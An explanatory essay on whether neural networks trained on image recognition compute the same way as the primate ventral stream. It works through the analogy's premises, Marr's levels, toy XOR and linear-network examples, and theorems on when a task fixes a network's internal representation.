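# Whether networks trained on vision tasks recover the brain's computation

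## The analogy and the argument built on it

People recognise objects using a chain of brain areas called the ventral stream. Image-recognition networks are computer programs, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that engineers train to name what is in photographs as people would. The two are broadly similar in that both pass an image through successive layers of simple units and owe much of their ability to learning. Some researchers infer that a network that learns the task well enough will perform the same computation as the brain, with the same internal steps as well as the same answers. If they are right, neuroscientists have a working model of vision that they can take apart at will. The inference depends on what "the same" means and on several assumptions that people who draw the analogy often leave unstated.

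### A photograph in the brain and in a network

When a person looks at a photograph of a dog, cells in the retina turn the light into electrical signals. These travel through a relay deep in the brain, the lateral geniculate nucleus, to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head, then to areas V2 and V4, and on to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). The cortical part of this route, from V1 to IT, is called the ventral stream. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, put the delay between one area and the next at about 10 milliseconds, so activity specific to the image has spread through much of IT about 100 milliseconds after the light reaches the eye. Damage to IT can leave an animal able to see but poor at telling complex objects apart, although some studies found no such deficit.

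Recognizing a whippet is hard because no two views of it put the same pattern on the retina. The dog may be near or far, in shadow, or half behind a sofa. DiCarlo and colleagues describe the problem geometrically, treating the activity of a thousand cells as one point in a space of a thousand dimensions. All possible views of the whippet then form a curved surface in that space, and all views of a cat form another. In the retina the two surfaces are tangled together like crumpled sheets of paper. By IT they are flatter and far enough apart for a flat boundary to divide them. Applying that boundary takes only a simple calculation, which multiplies each cell's firing rate by a weight, adds up the products, and checks whether the total passes a threshold. With only a few hundred IT cells, this calculation identifies objects well even when their position and size change. The ventral stream puts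 the information already in the retina into a form that a weighted sum can extract, without adding any information about the whippet. The three reviewers did not know which algorithm achieves this.

Now give the same photograph to AlexNet, the network that made the approach famous when it won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues at the University of Toronto described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The photograph enters as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A unit in the first layer takes the numbers from a small patch of the grid, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the products together with a constant. If the sum is positive the unit passes it on; otherwise it passes on zero. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, write the general rule for a layer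 as

r⁽ˡ⁾ = f(W⁽ˡ⁾ r⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾),

where r⁽ˡ⁾ is the list of activities in layer l, W⁽ˡ⁾ the table of weights leading into it, b⁽ˡ⁾ the constants, and f a simple nonlinear function such as max(x, 0).

The early layers apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. This operation is called convolution. A filter whose weights match a slanted edge therefore produces a map of where those edges are. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so the response persists if the edge moves a little. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, some followed by pooling, and then layers in which each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before it. Its 1,000 outputs give the probability of each category, such as "whippet" or "tabby cat". The network has about 60 million adjustable numbers.

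Nobody writes in a rule about whippets. The weights start out random, and so does the first answer. A training program compares that answer with the label a person has approved, computes a loss (a number that grows with the mismatch), and works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. Then it moves each weight a small step in the helpful direction:

Δθ = −η ∂L/∂θ,

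with θ for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. Backpropagation is the procedure that computes these slopes efficiently, from the last layer back to the first. After many passes through more than a million labelled photographs, the network names most new ones correctly.

### What engineers designed and what training produced

Much of the resemblance between these two stories exists because engineers copied the biology. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, recorded from single cells in forty anaesthetised cats. They classed 233 of their 303 cells as simple. A typical simple cell responded to a bar or edge at one place and one angle, and turning the bar by more than 5 or 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. They called the other 70 cells complex. These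 also had a preferred angle but tolerated shifts in position. To explain the difference, they proposed that a complex cell receives signals from several simple cells with the same preferred angle and staggered positions, so that an edge anywhere in the region activates at least one of them. They called the proposal tentative and warned against taking it literally.

Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, based his network on the proposed hierarchy of simple and complex cells in the visual cortex. It had S-cells modelled on simple cells and C-cells modelled on complex cells, and it repeated the pair several times. All the S-cells in one sheet used the same weights at different positions, as in the convolutional layers of modern networks. Fukushima knew of direct connections from the geniculate relay to complex cells, which contradicted the strict hierarchy, but he kept it as an approximation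 of the main flow of information. He also conceded that nobody knew whether real synapses stay uniform across a sheet as they change, or by what mechanism they could. His network learned without labels. Training with labels and backpropagation came in 1989, with a small convolutional network that read handwritten digits. AlexNet is a much larger descendant of that network.

Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, concludes that similarities between a network and the brain can count as evidence that they compute the same thing only if nobody engineered those similarities. Stacked layers, local filters and pooling don't count, because people built them into the network.

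After training, many filters in AlexNet's first layer look like Gabor functions, which are striped patches that fade towards their edges. Neuroscientists use these functions to model cells in V1, and *Brain-inspired algorithms for processing of visual data* (2021) notes the resemblance. Units in later layers respond to parts of objects, and some respond to whole faces. In 2014, two groups found that the later layers of such networks matched activity in IT better than earlier models had.

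The Gabor filters are the right kind of surprise, but networks develop them at an earlier stage than the brain does. In primates, cells in the retina and the geniculate relay respond to spots of light or dark, and a preference for angles becomes dominant only in V1. Networks usually acquire that preference in their first layer. Lindsay describes one network in which researchers narrowed the early connections, as the optic nerve does in the eye. That network responded to spots at an early stage and to edges at a later one. Producing this order took an anatomical constraint as well as training on labels.

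Engineers also built in differences from the brain. Cortex has no known mechanism that forces distant cells to share weights. xcorr's *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?*, a post on a neuroscience blog, treats weight sharing as a crude approximation that fails over larger distances, because human vision is sharp only at the centre of gaze and different things tend to appear in the upper and lower halves of the view. An artificial unit can excite one neighbour and inhibit another, which brain cells usually don't do. Cortical areas send many signals backwards, while a standard network sends none when it classifies a picture. Backpropagation also requires the exact values of weights further downstream, which Yang and Wang report that neuroscientists consider unrealistic. Lindsay answers that missing details make a model abstract without making it bad, which is fair as long as the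 claims made for the model are equally abstract.

### The argument in four premises

Fukushima already had the core of the argument in 1980. A network with a human being's capability for recognising patterns, he wrote, would give a powerful clue to the mechanism in the brain. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The visual system and an artificial network are both layered systems of simple units, and experience shapes both.
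2. Human labels are outputs of the brain's visual computation. A network that learns to reproduce them therefore copies the brain's input-output function, that is, which response the system gives to each image, whatever happens inside.
3. Few computations perform that function well.
4. Training finds one of those few.

It does not strictly follow from these premises that the trained network performs the brain's computation. If there were three good ways to recognise a whippet, the brain might have evolved one and the network learned another. The conclusion follows only if "few" means close to "one", or if the likeness in the first premise, or some other shared pressure, steers both systems to the same solution.

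The premise about labels deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, even though it sounds the safest. Most of these networks learned from ImageNet, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains where its labels came from. The organisers took category names from WordNet, a dictionary-like database, and typed them into image search engines, along with variants such as "whippet dog" and translations into other languages. They then paid online workers to look at the results alongside a definition of the category and say whether each picture contained the object. A picture entered the collection once a convincing majority had said yes. For the 2012 contest, this gave about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, 120 of them breeds of dog. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) stresses that, as a result, the workers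 validated a single proposed name and did not classify the picture themselves. Choosing among all 1,000 names would have been infeasible for untrained people.

So the word "whippet" came from a database and a search engine, and the human visual system contributed a "yes". That "yes" is still an output of the ventral stream and much else in the brain, so the premise holds in a weakened form. But an independent check of ImageNet found 99.7% of the labels it sampled correct. Labels that accurate carry information mostly about what is in the photograph, and any competent recogniser, whatever its internal design, would produce nearly the same ones. People's hesitations, mistakes and disagreements would give clues to how they in particular recognise objects, but a majority vote discards most of that information. The labels also give only one word per image for a finite set of images, while the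 brain's input-output function covers every image a person might ever see.

The argument then depends on the third premise, that few computations do the job well. Some people have thought this obvious. xcorr quotes Lindsay recalling that some colleagues were unimpressed by the first matches between networks and brains because "obviously anything that does vision well will look like the brain". The intuition is reasonable, since fewer procedures can do a more demanding task. Many can tell a black square from a white one, but for decades engineers could find none that recognised objects in ordinary photographs as well as people do. Still, a solution can be hard to find without being the only one, and DiCarlo and colleagues allowed for the possibility of an artificial system that equals human performance and looks nothing like a real brain.

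As for the fourth premise, gradient descent guarantees very little. It lowers the loss on the training images, starting from random weights. Yang and Wang point out that training may miss a good solution even when the architecture permits one. A network might also score well by relying on cues that work only for the images in the collection, such as the grass behind the dogs. It would then have learned a different input-output function from the human one, and there would be little reason to ask whether the two share the same steps.

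### Imitating people, or facing the same world

Two different arguments lie behind these premises, and people conflate them. The first is that the labels come from brains, so a network that learns to imitate them also picks up something of how brains work. The second doesn't depend on who made the labels. Objects have edges, surfaces and parts, and light falls on them in regular ways, so any system that must recognise them with limited resources will end up exploiting the same regularities. Yang and Wang state this second argument in general terms. In their account, evolution put brains under pressure to compute robustly and efficiently, and training optimises networks under constraints of their own. When the right goal and constraints produce a brain-like network, they are a clue to the pressures that shaped the brain.

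Brains do not learn to see from labels, which is a problem for the imitation version. DiCarlo and colleagues note that the vast majority of images an animal meets are unlabeled, and they suspect that the ventral stream instead relies on the fact that views close together in time usually show the same object. They also report that IT in monkeys and its likely counterpart in humans group objects in strongly similar ways, though monkeys have no words for them. This similarity fits common ancestry as well as it fits the idea of a shared world, so it cannot count as a case of two systems independently reaching the same solution.

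The versions predict different results when an experimenter changes the training. Suppose the experimenter removes the labels and uses self-supervised training, in which a network learns from images alone, for example by matching two altered views of one picture. The network's likeness to the brain should shrink if it comes from imitating people, but survive if it comes from the visual world. In the second case, the likeness should weaken when the images become unnatural.

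### What "the same computation" could mean

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information. The first is its function, meaning what it works out and why. The second is its algorithm, meaning the representations it uses and the steps that turn one into the next. The third is its implementation, meaning the physical material that carries out the steps. Marr called the level of function "computational theory". This can be confusing because "computation" in the debate about brains and networks usually means the sequence of internal steps, which Marr called the algorithm.

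Two pupils multiplying 17 by 24 can compute the same function with different algorithms. One works digit by digit with pencil and paper. The other looks up the logarithms of both numbers in a table, adds them, and uses the table to convert the sum back. Their answers alone will rarely show which method each used, but their errors might, because the first pupil may forget to carry and the second may be off in the last decimal place.

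Everyone agrees that brains and computer chips differ in implementation, and labels concern function. The four premises are an attempt to get from function to algorithm. Lindsay makes a related distinction between a functional model, which only has to match a system's outputs, and a mechanistic model, whose parts must also correspond to the system's parts, and treats convolutional networks as candidates for the more demanding role. But parts can correspond more or less closely. It helps to separate five grades of sameness:

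1. *Same answers.* Brain and network give the same names to the same ordinary photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet tests this, and training aims directly at it.
2. *Same errors on new images.* The two also go wrong on the same pictures and in the same way, including pictures unlike any in the training set. There is one way to be right about a whippet and many ways to be wrong, so shared errors are stronger evidence.
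3. *Same information, linearly readable.* A weighted sum of the network's units predicts the brain's responses to new images. Researchers call the success of this prediction an encoding score. In the stricter condition of weak alignment, the two patterns of activity match after a linear transformation (more exactly an affine one, which may also shift the origin).
4. *Same units.* Single units in the network match single cells in the brain, apart from their order and scale. This is strong alignment.
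5. *Same steps with the same causal roles.* Corresponding parts do corresponding work in producing the answer, so that silencing a part of the network changes its behaviour as silencing the matching part changes the brain's.

Without the word "linearly", the condition in the third grade would rule out almost nothing, because the retina, or even the camera, already holds all the information about the whippet that any later stage will have. Linear readability depends on how far the processing has got.

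xcorr's *How can a neural network be like the brain?* lists three kinds of match between patterns of activity: unit by unit, up to a linear transformation, and an intermediate kind that preserves the distances between the responses to different images. The post also names what its author would most like to have, a score for how well a virtual lesion in a network predicts the effect of a real lesion in a brain. When he wrote, no such score existed.

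Meeting a higher grade does not always imply meeting the lower ones. A layer could match IT up to a linear transformation while the network reads that layer out with different weights and so gives different answers. Two systems could also agree in every answer and error but have no units in common. Only the fifth grade amounts to the same computation in the full sense, so a researcher who measures one of the others needs a further argument to conclude that the computation is the same.

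### Why interpretability researchers care

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the internal parts of trained networks do, have a practical interest in the question. If networks converge on features that brains also use, people may find those features understandable. Chris Olah, a prominent researcher in the field, wrote in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning [rough note]* (2021) that he used to think the link with neuroscience was superficial. He changed his mind after repeatedly finding things in networks that neuroscientists had already found. The latest example at the time was a set of units in a network called CLIP that respond to one subject across different kinds of image.

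Olah compares this with convergent evolution. Bats and dolphins developed echolocation separately, and separately trained networks repeatedly develop the same features, a pattern he and his collaborators call universality. He acknowledges that the analogy has a weak point, because the famous biological cases concern a shared ability, while universality concerns internal parts, which is more like two lineages evolving the same chemical. In terms of the grades, echolocation is a case of matching answers, but Olah's claim requires matching units.

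He also warns that the note is speculative and non-rigorous, leans towards his own work, and contains views he might drop on further thought. It reports resemblances that one investigator recognized after the fact, and it does not count the features that had no counterpart in the brain.

The note also does not claim that brain-like features are easier to understand. That is a separate hope, and recordings from IT cortex give some reason to doubt it. DiCarlo and colleagues show a typical IT cell that responded strongly to roughly a tenth of 213 object images, which had nothing obvious in common. Even if a network's units matched such cells one for one, researchers might still not understand what the units represent.

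## Mathematical results on whether a task fixes the computation that solves it

The third premise is that few computations do a demanding visual task well. Nobody can list every network that does such a task, so theorists have studied cases small enough to solve completely and proved theorems about networks in general. Both kinds of work show that networks can solve the same task using many different internal computations. The theorems also describe conditions under which the task fixes the computation.

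### Two ways to compute XOR

XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and answers 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A single weighted sum with a threshold cannot compute it, so a network needs a hidden layer, meaning a layer between input and output. Two hidden units are enough if they work like AlexNet's, which engineers call ReLUs (rectified linear units), with ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Here are two networks that do the job:

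- Difference network: y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- Counting network: y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The difference network measures how far apart the inputs are. The counting network counts the ones and subtracts 2 if there are two. The table shows the activity of the two hidden units (the hidden code) for each input.

| Input | Correct answer | Difference network: code | Difference network: answer | Counting network: code | Counting network: answer |
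|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (2, 1) | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | not part of the task | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |

The difference network and the counting network give the same answers on the entire task, but their internal codes have almost nothing in common. The difference network gives 00 and 11 the same code, while the counting network separates them and merges 01 with 10. As a result, no rule, linear or nonlinear, can translate either code into the other. A rule that started from the difference network's code would have to turn (0, 0) into both (0, 0) and (2, 1), and a rule in the opposite direction would fail on 01 and 10. The two networks therefore can't be weakly aligned, since weak alignment requires a linear translation.

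Ordinary training produces both kinds. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained 1,000 two-unit networks on XOR from different random weights, with the inputs coded as −1 and +1. The 296 networks that reached an error close to zero fell into six types, which form two families. In one family, 140 networks relied on the difference between the inputs, and in the other, 156 relied on their sum. The two networks in the table are rescaled versions of two of the six types. The patterns of which inputs a network treated as alike were nearly uncorrelated between the two families.

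The last row of the table suggests a reply, which is that the task tests too few inputs. At (0.5, 0.5), which the task never tests, one network outputs 0 and the other outputs 1. The networks therefore compute different input-output functions, and testing that input would have distinguished them. If networks could differ only in this way, careful behavioural testing could settle the whole question.

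### Networks that agree on every input

It is not the only way. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed a network simple enough to solve completely. It has two tables of weights and no nonlinearity, so that

y = W₂W₁x,

where x is the input, h = W₁x the hidden activity and y the output. Take any invertible table of numbers Q, replace W₁ with QW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The new output is W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x, and since Q⁻¹Q cancels, it equals the old one for every possible input. No behavioural test can reveal the change.

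The hidden layer does change. Suppose the network adds two numbers, with h = x and W₂ = (1, 1). Let Q = diag(3, 1/3), which triples the first hidden unit's activity and cuts the second's to a third. The readout weights become (1/3, 3) to compensate.

| Input | Hidden activity before | Hidden activity after | Output in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1/3) | 1 |
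| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 1/3) | 2 |

Before the change, the pattern for (1, 1) is at a distance of 1 from the patterns for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Afterwards, these distances are 1/3 and 3, respectively. The cosine of the angle between patterns, another common measure of similarity, is 0.71 for both pairs before the change and 0.99 and 0.11 after it. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares two systems by whether they represent the same pairs of inputs similarly, would show a difference between two networks that behave identically.

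A linear regression would find none, because Q is linear and Q⁻¹ undoes it. The two versions are weakly aligned. But such networks can differ by more than Q, because a hidden layer may also carry information that the task does not need, as long as the readout ignores it or cancels it. A network that adds two numbers needs only their sum in its hidden layer, but one that keeps both numbers there is just as correct. A regression can predict the sum from the two numbers, but not the reverse. In simulations by Braun and colleagues, how well one hidden layer predicted another depended mainly on such differences in unneeded information, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function.

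All the error-minimising solutions can be sorted into four classes, some of which contain others, according to what the network keeps as small as possible. Size is measured as a sum of squares.

| Class | What the network minimises besides its error | Similarities between hidden patterns |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares solutions | The overall map W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
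| Minimum representation-norm solutions | Hidden activity plus readout weights | Unique |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | Both tables of weights | Unique |

In one example of an almost arbitrary representation, a network learned to place items in a hierarchy of categories, and the researchers chose a solution in which the items' hidden patterns, when plotted, formed the shape of an elephant. The network still placed every item correctly. The paper calls representations like this *task-agnostic*. In the two economical classes, the patterns can still rotate as a group, but the training data determine all the similarities between them. The paper calls these representations *task-specific*. On the hierarchy task, minimising hidden activity and readout weights produced similar patterns for items close together in the hierarchy.

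Why would a brain or a network be economical? Noise offers one answer, but only noise in the right place. If an error ξ creeps into the input, it reaches the output as W₂W₁ξ. Its effect depends only on the product of the weights, which Q leaves alone, so a need to withstand noisy input puts no useful limit on the hidden layer. Now let the weights themselves be noisy. A disturbance Ξ₂ in the readout weights changes the output by Ξ₂h, which grows with the hidden activity. A disturbance Ξ₁ in the input weights changes it by W₂Ξ₁x, which grows with the readout weights. A robust network has to keep both small. With the noise suitably scaled, the expected damage is proportional to

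‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

plus a constant, where X is the table of all training inputs. This is exactly the quantity that defines the minimum representation-norm class. In the adding example it is 6 before the change and about 27 after it. Its lowest possible value is about 4.9, which the network reaches by keeping only the sum x₁ + x₂ in its hidden layer. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) then evoke the same pattern, as they should if the representation follows the task.

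Connections between brain cells fluctuate, so the need to tolerate noisy weights is a plausible reason for brains to hold task-specific representations. Braun and colleagues proved that good performance on new data also does not determine the hidden layer's representation in these networks, so it is not such a reason. They conclude that two systems may share a representation because both need to tolerate noisy weights or because their training method favours small weights, and they warn against assuming either cause without justification.

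The same researchers also demonstrated this in a nonlinear network. They trained a network with 1,024 ReLU units to read handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden activity for 1,024 of the images into a picture of two elephants without changing its classification of any training image. Theiss and colleagues worked out the mathematics for networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. Every function-preserving change they consider can be reduced to adding, duplicating or rescaling units. For example, a unit with an outgoing weight of zero has no effect on the network's output but is still included in a comparison of activity.

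These freedoms grow with the size of the network. Suppose a researcher shows P images to a brain and to a ReLU network, measures how similarly each system responds to each pair of images, and correlates the two sets of similarities, as RSA does. If no image's pixel values are a weighted average of the others' (with negative weights allowed), then P(P − 1)/2 − 1 spare units are enough to bring that correlation as close as one likes to +1 or −1 without changing the function the network computes. For 100 images, that is 4,949 units. The theorem proves only that such networks exist, and ordinary training may never produce one.

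A preference for small weights also helps here because, under mild conditions, all the networks that implement a given function with the smallest possible weights have the same set of similarities, whatever their width. But this preference does not always determine which function a network learns. The two most common types of XOR solution in the experiment come from opposite families. Up to scale, one computes |x₁ − x₂| minus a constant, and the other computes a constant minus |x₁ + x₂|. Their weights have exactly the same total size, so a preference for small weights does not favor either one, even though no rule can translate one network's code into the other's.

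### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

XOR is a trivial task, and a linear network can only compute weighted sums. Recognising objects in photographs is much harder, which might remove the freedom to solve the task in different ways. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argued this in 2024. Their *contravariance principle* holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions, and that those solutions resemble each other more. The principle applies to solutions to the same task, unlike the Platonic representation hypothesis, a conjecture about networks that learn different tasks in the same world.

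Under the principle, one task is harder than another if every system that solves the first also solves the second, so the harder task's solutions are a subset of the easier task's. For example, if XOR also required the answer 0 at (0.5, 0.5), the counting network would no longer solve it. The principle comes with advice to begin experiments with demanding, natural tasks, because simplified ones have many solutions that have little to do with the brain's.

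By this definition, harder tasks have no more solutions than easier ones, but the definition does not guarantee that the remaining solutions resemble each other. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper about the control of movement, argues that dissimilarity matters more than number, because a few very different solutions leave a system more freedom than many near-copies of one. Removing solutions from a set can never increase the greatest difference between any two of them, but it can easily leave that difference unchanged. If a harder version of a task eliminated hundreds of intermediate solutions and spared one at each extreme, the brain might still use one of those two solutions and the network the other.

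The principle also compares tasks for a network of fixed size, whereas engineers usually build bigger networks for harder tasks. Theiss and colleagues point out that the extra units can then add enough freedom to offset the harder task's constraints, so the range of possible representations need not shrink.

### From similar layers to matching units

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned the principle into theorems in *Contravariance Theory*. Their main results cover networks that alternate weighted sums with ReLU or softplus units (softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU). Their proofs use a measure of difficulty based on *used axes*.

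An axis is the dimension of a layer's activity that belongs to one unit. A ReLU's axis is used if the inputs that occur in the task push the unit's total both above and below zero, and the next layer gives the unit a nonzero weight. The total must fall on both sides of zero because a unit that is always on just passes its total along, so a weighted sum could replace it, and a unit that is always off contributes nothing. The difficulty of the task for a given layer is the smallest number of used axes, m, with which a network of that design can reach the required accuracy.

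The *weak-strong equivalence theorem* applies to two networks that are weakly aligned at two successive layers, with activity measured before the nonlinearity. Such networks are also strongly aligned at the earlier layer, meaning that each used unit in one matches a distinct unit in the other, apart from scale. If the layer has d units and the task needs m of them, at least a fraction m/d match. For example, if a layer has 300 units and the task needs 240, at least 80% of the units match.

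The proof for ReLUs relies on creases. The graph of a ReLU's output against its input bends at zero, so a whole layer's output has a crease along each set of inputs where some unit's total is zero. An affine map that keeps different points apart can stretch, turn and shift the output, but it can't remove or add a crease. If one network's two units receive the totals z₁ and z₂, and another's receive z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, a linear map turns one pair into the other before the ReLUs act. No affine map can do so afterwards, because the first network's creases lie along z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0 and the second's lie along the two diagonals. Two networks that match up to such maps both before and after the ReLUs must therefore have their creases in the same places. Since each crease belongs to a single unit, the networks' units must also correspond.

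Q can mix the hidden units of a linear network freely because linear networks have no creases. In a ReLU network, mixing units moves the creases, but rescaling a unit by a positive factor does not. The change diag(3, 1/3) from the adding example is a rescaling, so it is also possible in a ReLU network. Two networks can therefore match unit for unit and still differ under RSA. Yamins and Nayebi accept this and build the result of Theiss and colleagues into their theory. The similarities that RSA measures split into a core, to which the theorem applies, and a remainder produced by duplicated, rescaled or idle units, which can be much larger than the core.

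The weak-strong theorem assumes the resemblance of two successive layers, so it does not explain why separately trained networks should resemble each other at all. The *zippering theorem* assumes only that the final layers are weakly aligned, that both networks are minimal, and that their weights are generic. *Minimal* means, roughly, that every unit in a layer makes a contribution that no combination of the others could replace. *Generic* means that the weights avoid certain exceptional combinations. Under these assumptions, the units in the layer before the last must match. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier layer in turn, back towards the input, like a zip closing.

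Each step of the zip uses the fact that a layer's activity is a weighted sum of nonlinear terms, one for each unit in the previous layer. If two networks produce the same sums from minimal sets of terms, the terms must be the same, apart from order and scale. Different terms can sometimes add up to the same result, but the paper proves that these exceptions have measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous range would produce one with probability zero.

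Real networks never match perfectly, so both theorems have approximate versions. In the approximate zippering theorem, the mismatch at the final layer may grow by some factor with each step back towards the input, and the guarantee depends on the square of the total growth. If the factor were 2, the mismatch could grow 32-fold over five layers, and the square of that growth would be 1,024. The factors depend on the network, and Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated them for any standard design. Until somebody does, we cannot use the theorem to predict how many units two copies of AlexNet will share.

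In a transformer, the design behind large language models and many recent vision models, each block has an attention branch, which mixes information from different positions in the input, and a branch of ordinary nonlinear units. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. The theory predicts matching parts inside the two branches but not among the individual coordinates of the residual stream, which can match only up to a linear map. The reason is similar to the Q trick. The stream accumulates sums without applying a nonlinearity to each coordinate, so nothing ties information to a particular coordinate. Comparing two transformers coordinate by coordinate in the residual stream could therefore miss a real correspondence elsewhere in the block.

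### Whether brains and trained networks meet the conditions

Yamins and Nayebi describe convergence between brains and networks as probably "mathematically inevitable", but for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks. Laid out in full, the conditions are these:

- *Design:* both systems consist of layers that alternate weighted sums with suitable nonlinear units. The paper extends the results to networks of unequal depth and discusses other designs, including recurrent ones.
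- *Difficulty:* the task forces the network to use all or most of the units in a layer.
- *Matching layers:* two successive layers (for the weak-strong theorem) or the final layers (for zippering) agree up to an affine map on all the inputs in the task.
- *Minimality:* no unit in the compared layers is redundant.
- *Generic weights:* the networks avoid the exceptional combinations.
- *Regularity*, for approximate zippering: no layer squashes its input so severely that a small mismatch at its output could hide a large one at its input.

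Requiring two networks to have matching final layers is much stricter than requiring them to give images the same labels. A label specifies only which of AlexNet's 1,000 probabilities should be highest, so two networks that both label an image "whippet" may assign completely different probabilities to the other 999 categories. It is unclear which brain activity should count as the final layer, since a label records only a person's spoken or typed answer.

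The paper leaves open whether brains and trained networks are minimal. It speculates that evolution favoured minimal brains because idle cells waste energy. For artificial networks, it argues that having more adjustable weights than necessary need not mean having more units than necessary. A typical layer in a vision transformer has 768 or 3,072 dimensions, which is modest for a task as broad as describing natural images, and language models keep improving as they grow, so the added capacity must be useful. This argument is reasonable but indirect. A direct test would be to remove units, or retrain a narrower network, and see when performance falls. If half the units in a layer were unnecessary, the theorem would guarantee a match for only half of that layer.

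The exceptions to the generic-weights condition have probability zero when weights are drawn at random, but training does not draw weights at random. Yamins and Nayebi see no particular reason for training to favor the exceptions, and they leave the question for future work. The XOR experiment suggests some caution. In 171 of its 296 successful runs, training settled on a type of solution that random weights would essentially never produce, in which the two units point in opposite directions and switch on and off along the same line.

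The original XOR pair shows how the conditions fail in practice. Both units of the difference network switch at the line x₁ = x₂. Because

ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) = 2 ReLU(t) − t,

one ReLU and a weighted sum could replace the two. In the counting network, x₁ + x₂ never falls below zero on the four inputs, so the unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) never switches off and is not a used unit. Each network therefore has two ReLUs where the task needs one. But pruning them does not make the networks alike. The crease that remains in the difference network lies along x₁ = x₂, and the one in the counting network along x₁ + x₂ = 1.

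The theorems don't apply to this pair of networks because the XOR task checks their answers at only four isolated points. The proofs require two networks to agree throughout a continuous region, where a crease in one network's output that the other lacked would make them disagree. These two networks don't agree throughout any patch of the square between the four points, however small. ImageNet is not obviously different, since its training photographs are also isolated points, in a space with one dimension for every pixel value. Light and viewpoint vary continuously, so the natural images from which the photographs were drawn may well fill the kind of region the theorems require, but training checks the network only at the photographs.

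The results of Braun and colleagues and those of Yamins and Nayebi are compatible, although one paper separates function from representation and the other links them. In the linear networks, the task determines the similarities between hidden patterns if the network also keeps its weights or activity small. In the ReLU networks, the task determines the units if the network also has no redundant ones. Without the added condition, networks of either kind can give the same answers with very different representations. The two groups disagree about how often real systems meet the condition.

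"Economy" can also mean different things. Minimising the norm of the representations uniquely determines the similarities between them, and so does minimising the norm of the weights, but the two generally give different similarities, even for the same function. A brain that saves on activity and a network that saves on the size of its weights could therefore both be economical and still have different similarities. To support the analogy between brains and networks, the third premise would have to be narrowed to the claim that few computations do the task well while economising on the same things as the brain.

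### One picture, two kinds of organisation

The examples so far are tiny or deliberately contrived. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) found a case where training produced the right outputs with a strange internal computation, though nobody was aiming for one. They could inspect this case completely. Their networks take the position of a pixel and return its colour. Running a network over all positions draws one picture, which is the network's entire input-output function. Each hidden unit also has a value at every position, so it can be drawn as a picture too.

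One of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw 15 pictures, picked one or more as parents, and got a new generation made by small random changes to the underlying networks. Nobody set a target, and over many generations one lineage produced a picture of a skull. The researchers then rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing its computation. They also trained a second network, with the same layout but random starting weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent.

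The copy was visually indistinguishable from the original, but its internal organisation differed. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The whole network contained only 24 distinct patterns. The trained copy had many more, most of them irregular patches, and left-right symmetry appeared only in its output layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the mouth or make one eye wink. Similar changes to the copy distorted the skull in ways that made no visual sense. The researchers call the copy's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*, meaning that the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, which interfere with features they should not affect.

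This experiment is unusually close to the argument about brains and labels, because one system learned from examples to imitate another's answers without reproducing its organisation. Kumar and colleagues similarly liken the bred network to a human brain and the copy to a language model trained on human output, though they call the analogy imperfect.

The researchers ran two further tests because the copy might contain the same neat features mixed across its units, as Q would mix them, which would make an orderly network look messy when examined one unit at a time. They re-expressed the activity along its main directions of variation, and they shifted all the weights at once in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of units. The copy's skull still fell apart, while the bred skull still changed in orderly ways. The two networks therefore respond differently to interference,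 which bears directly on whether their parts play the same causal roles, but there could still be a linear map between some of their layers.

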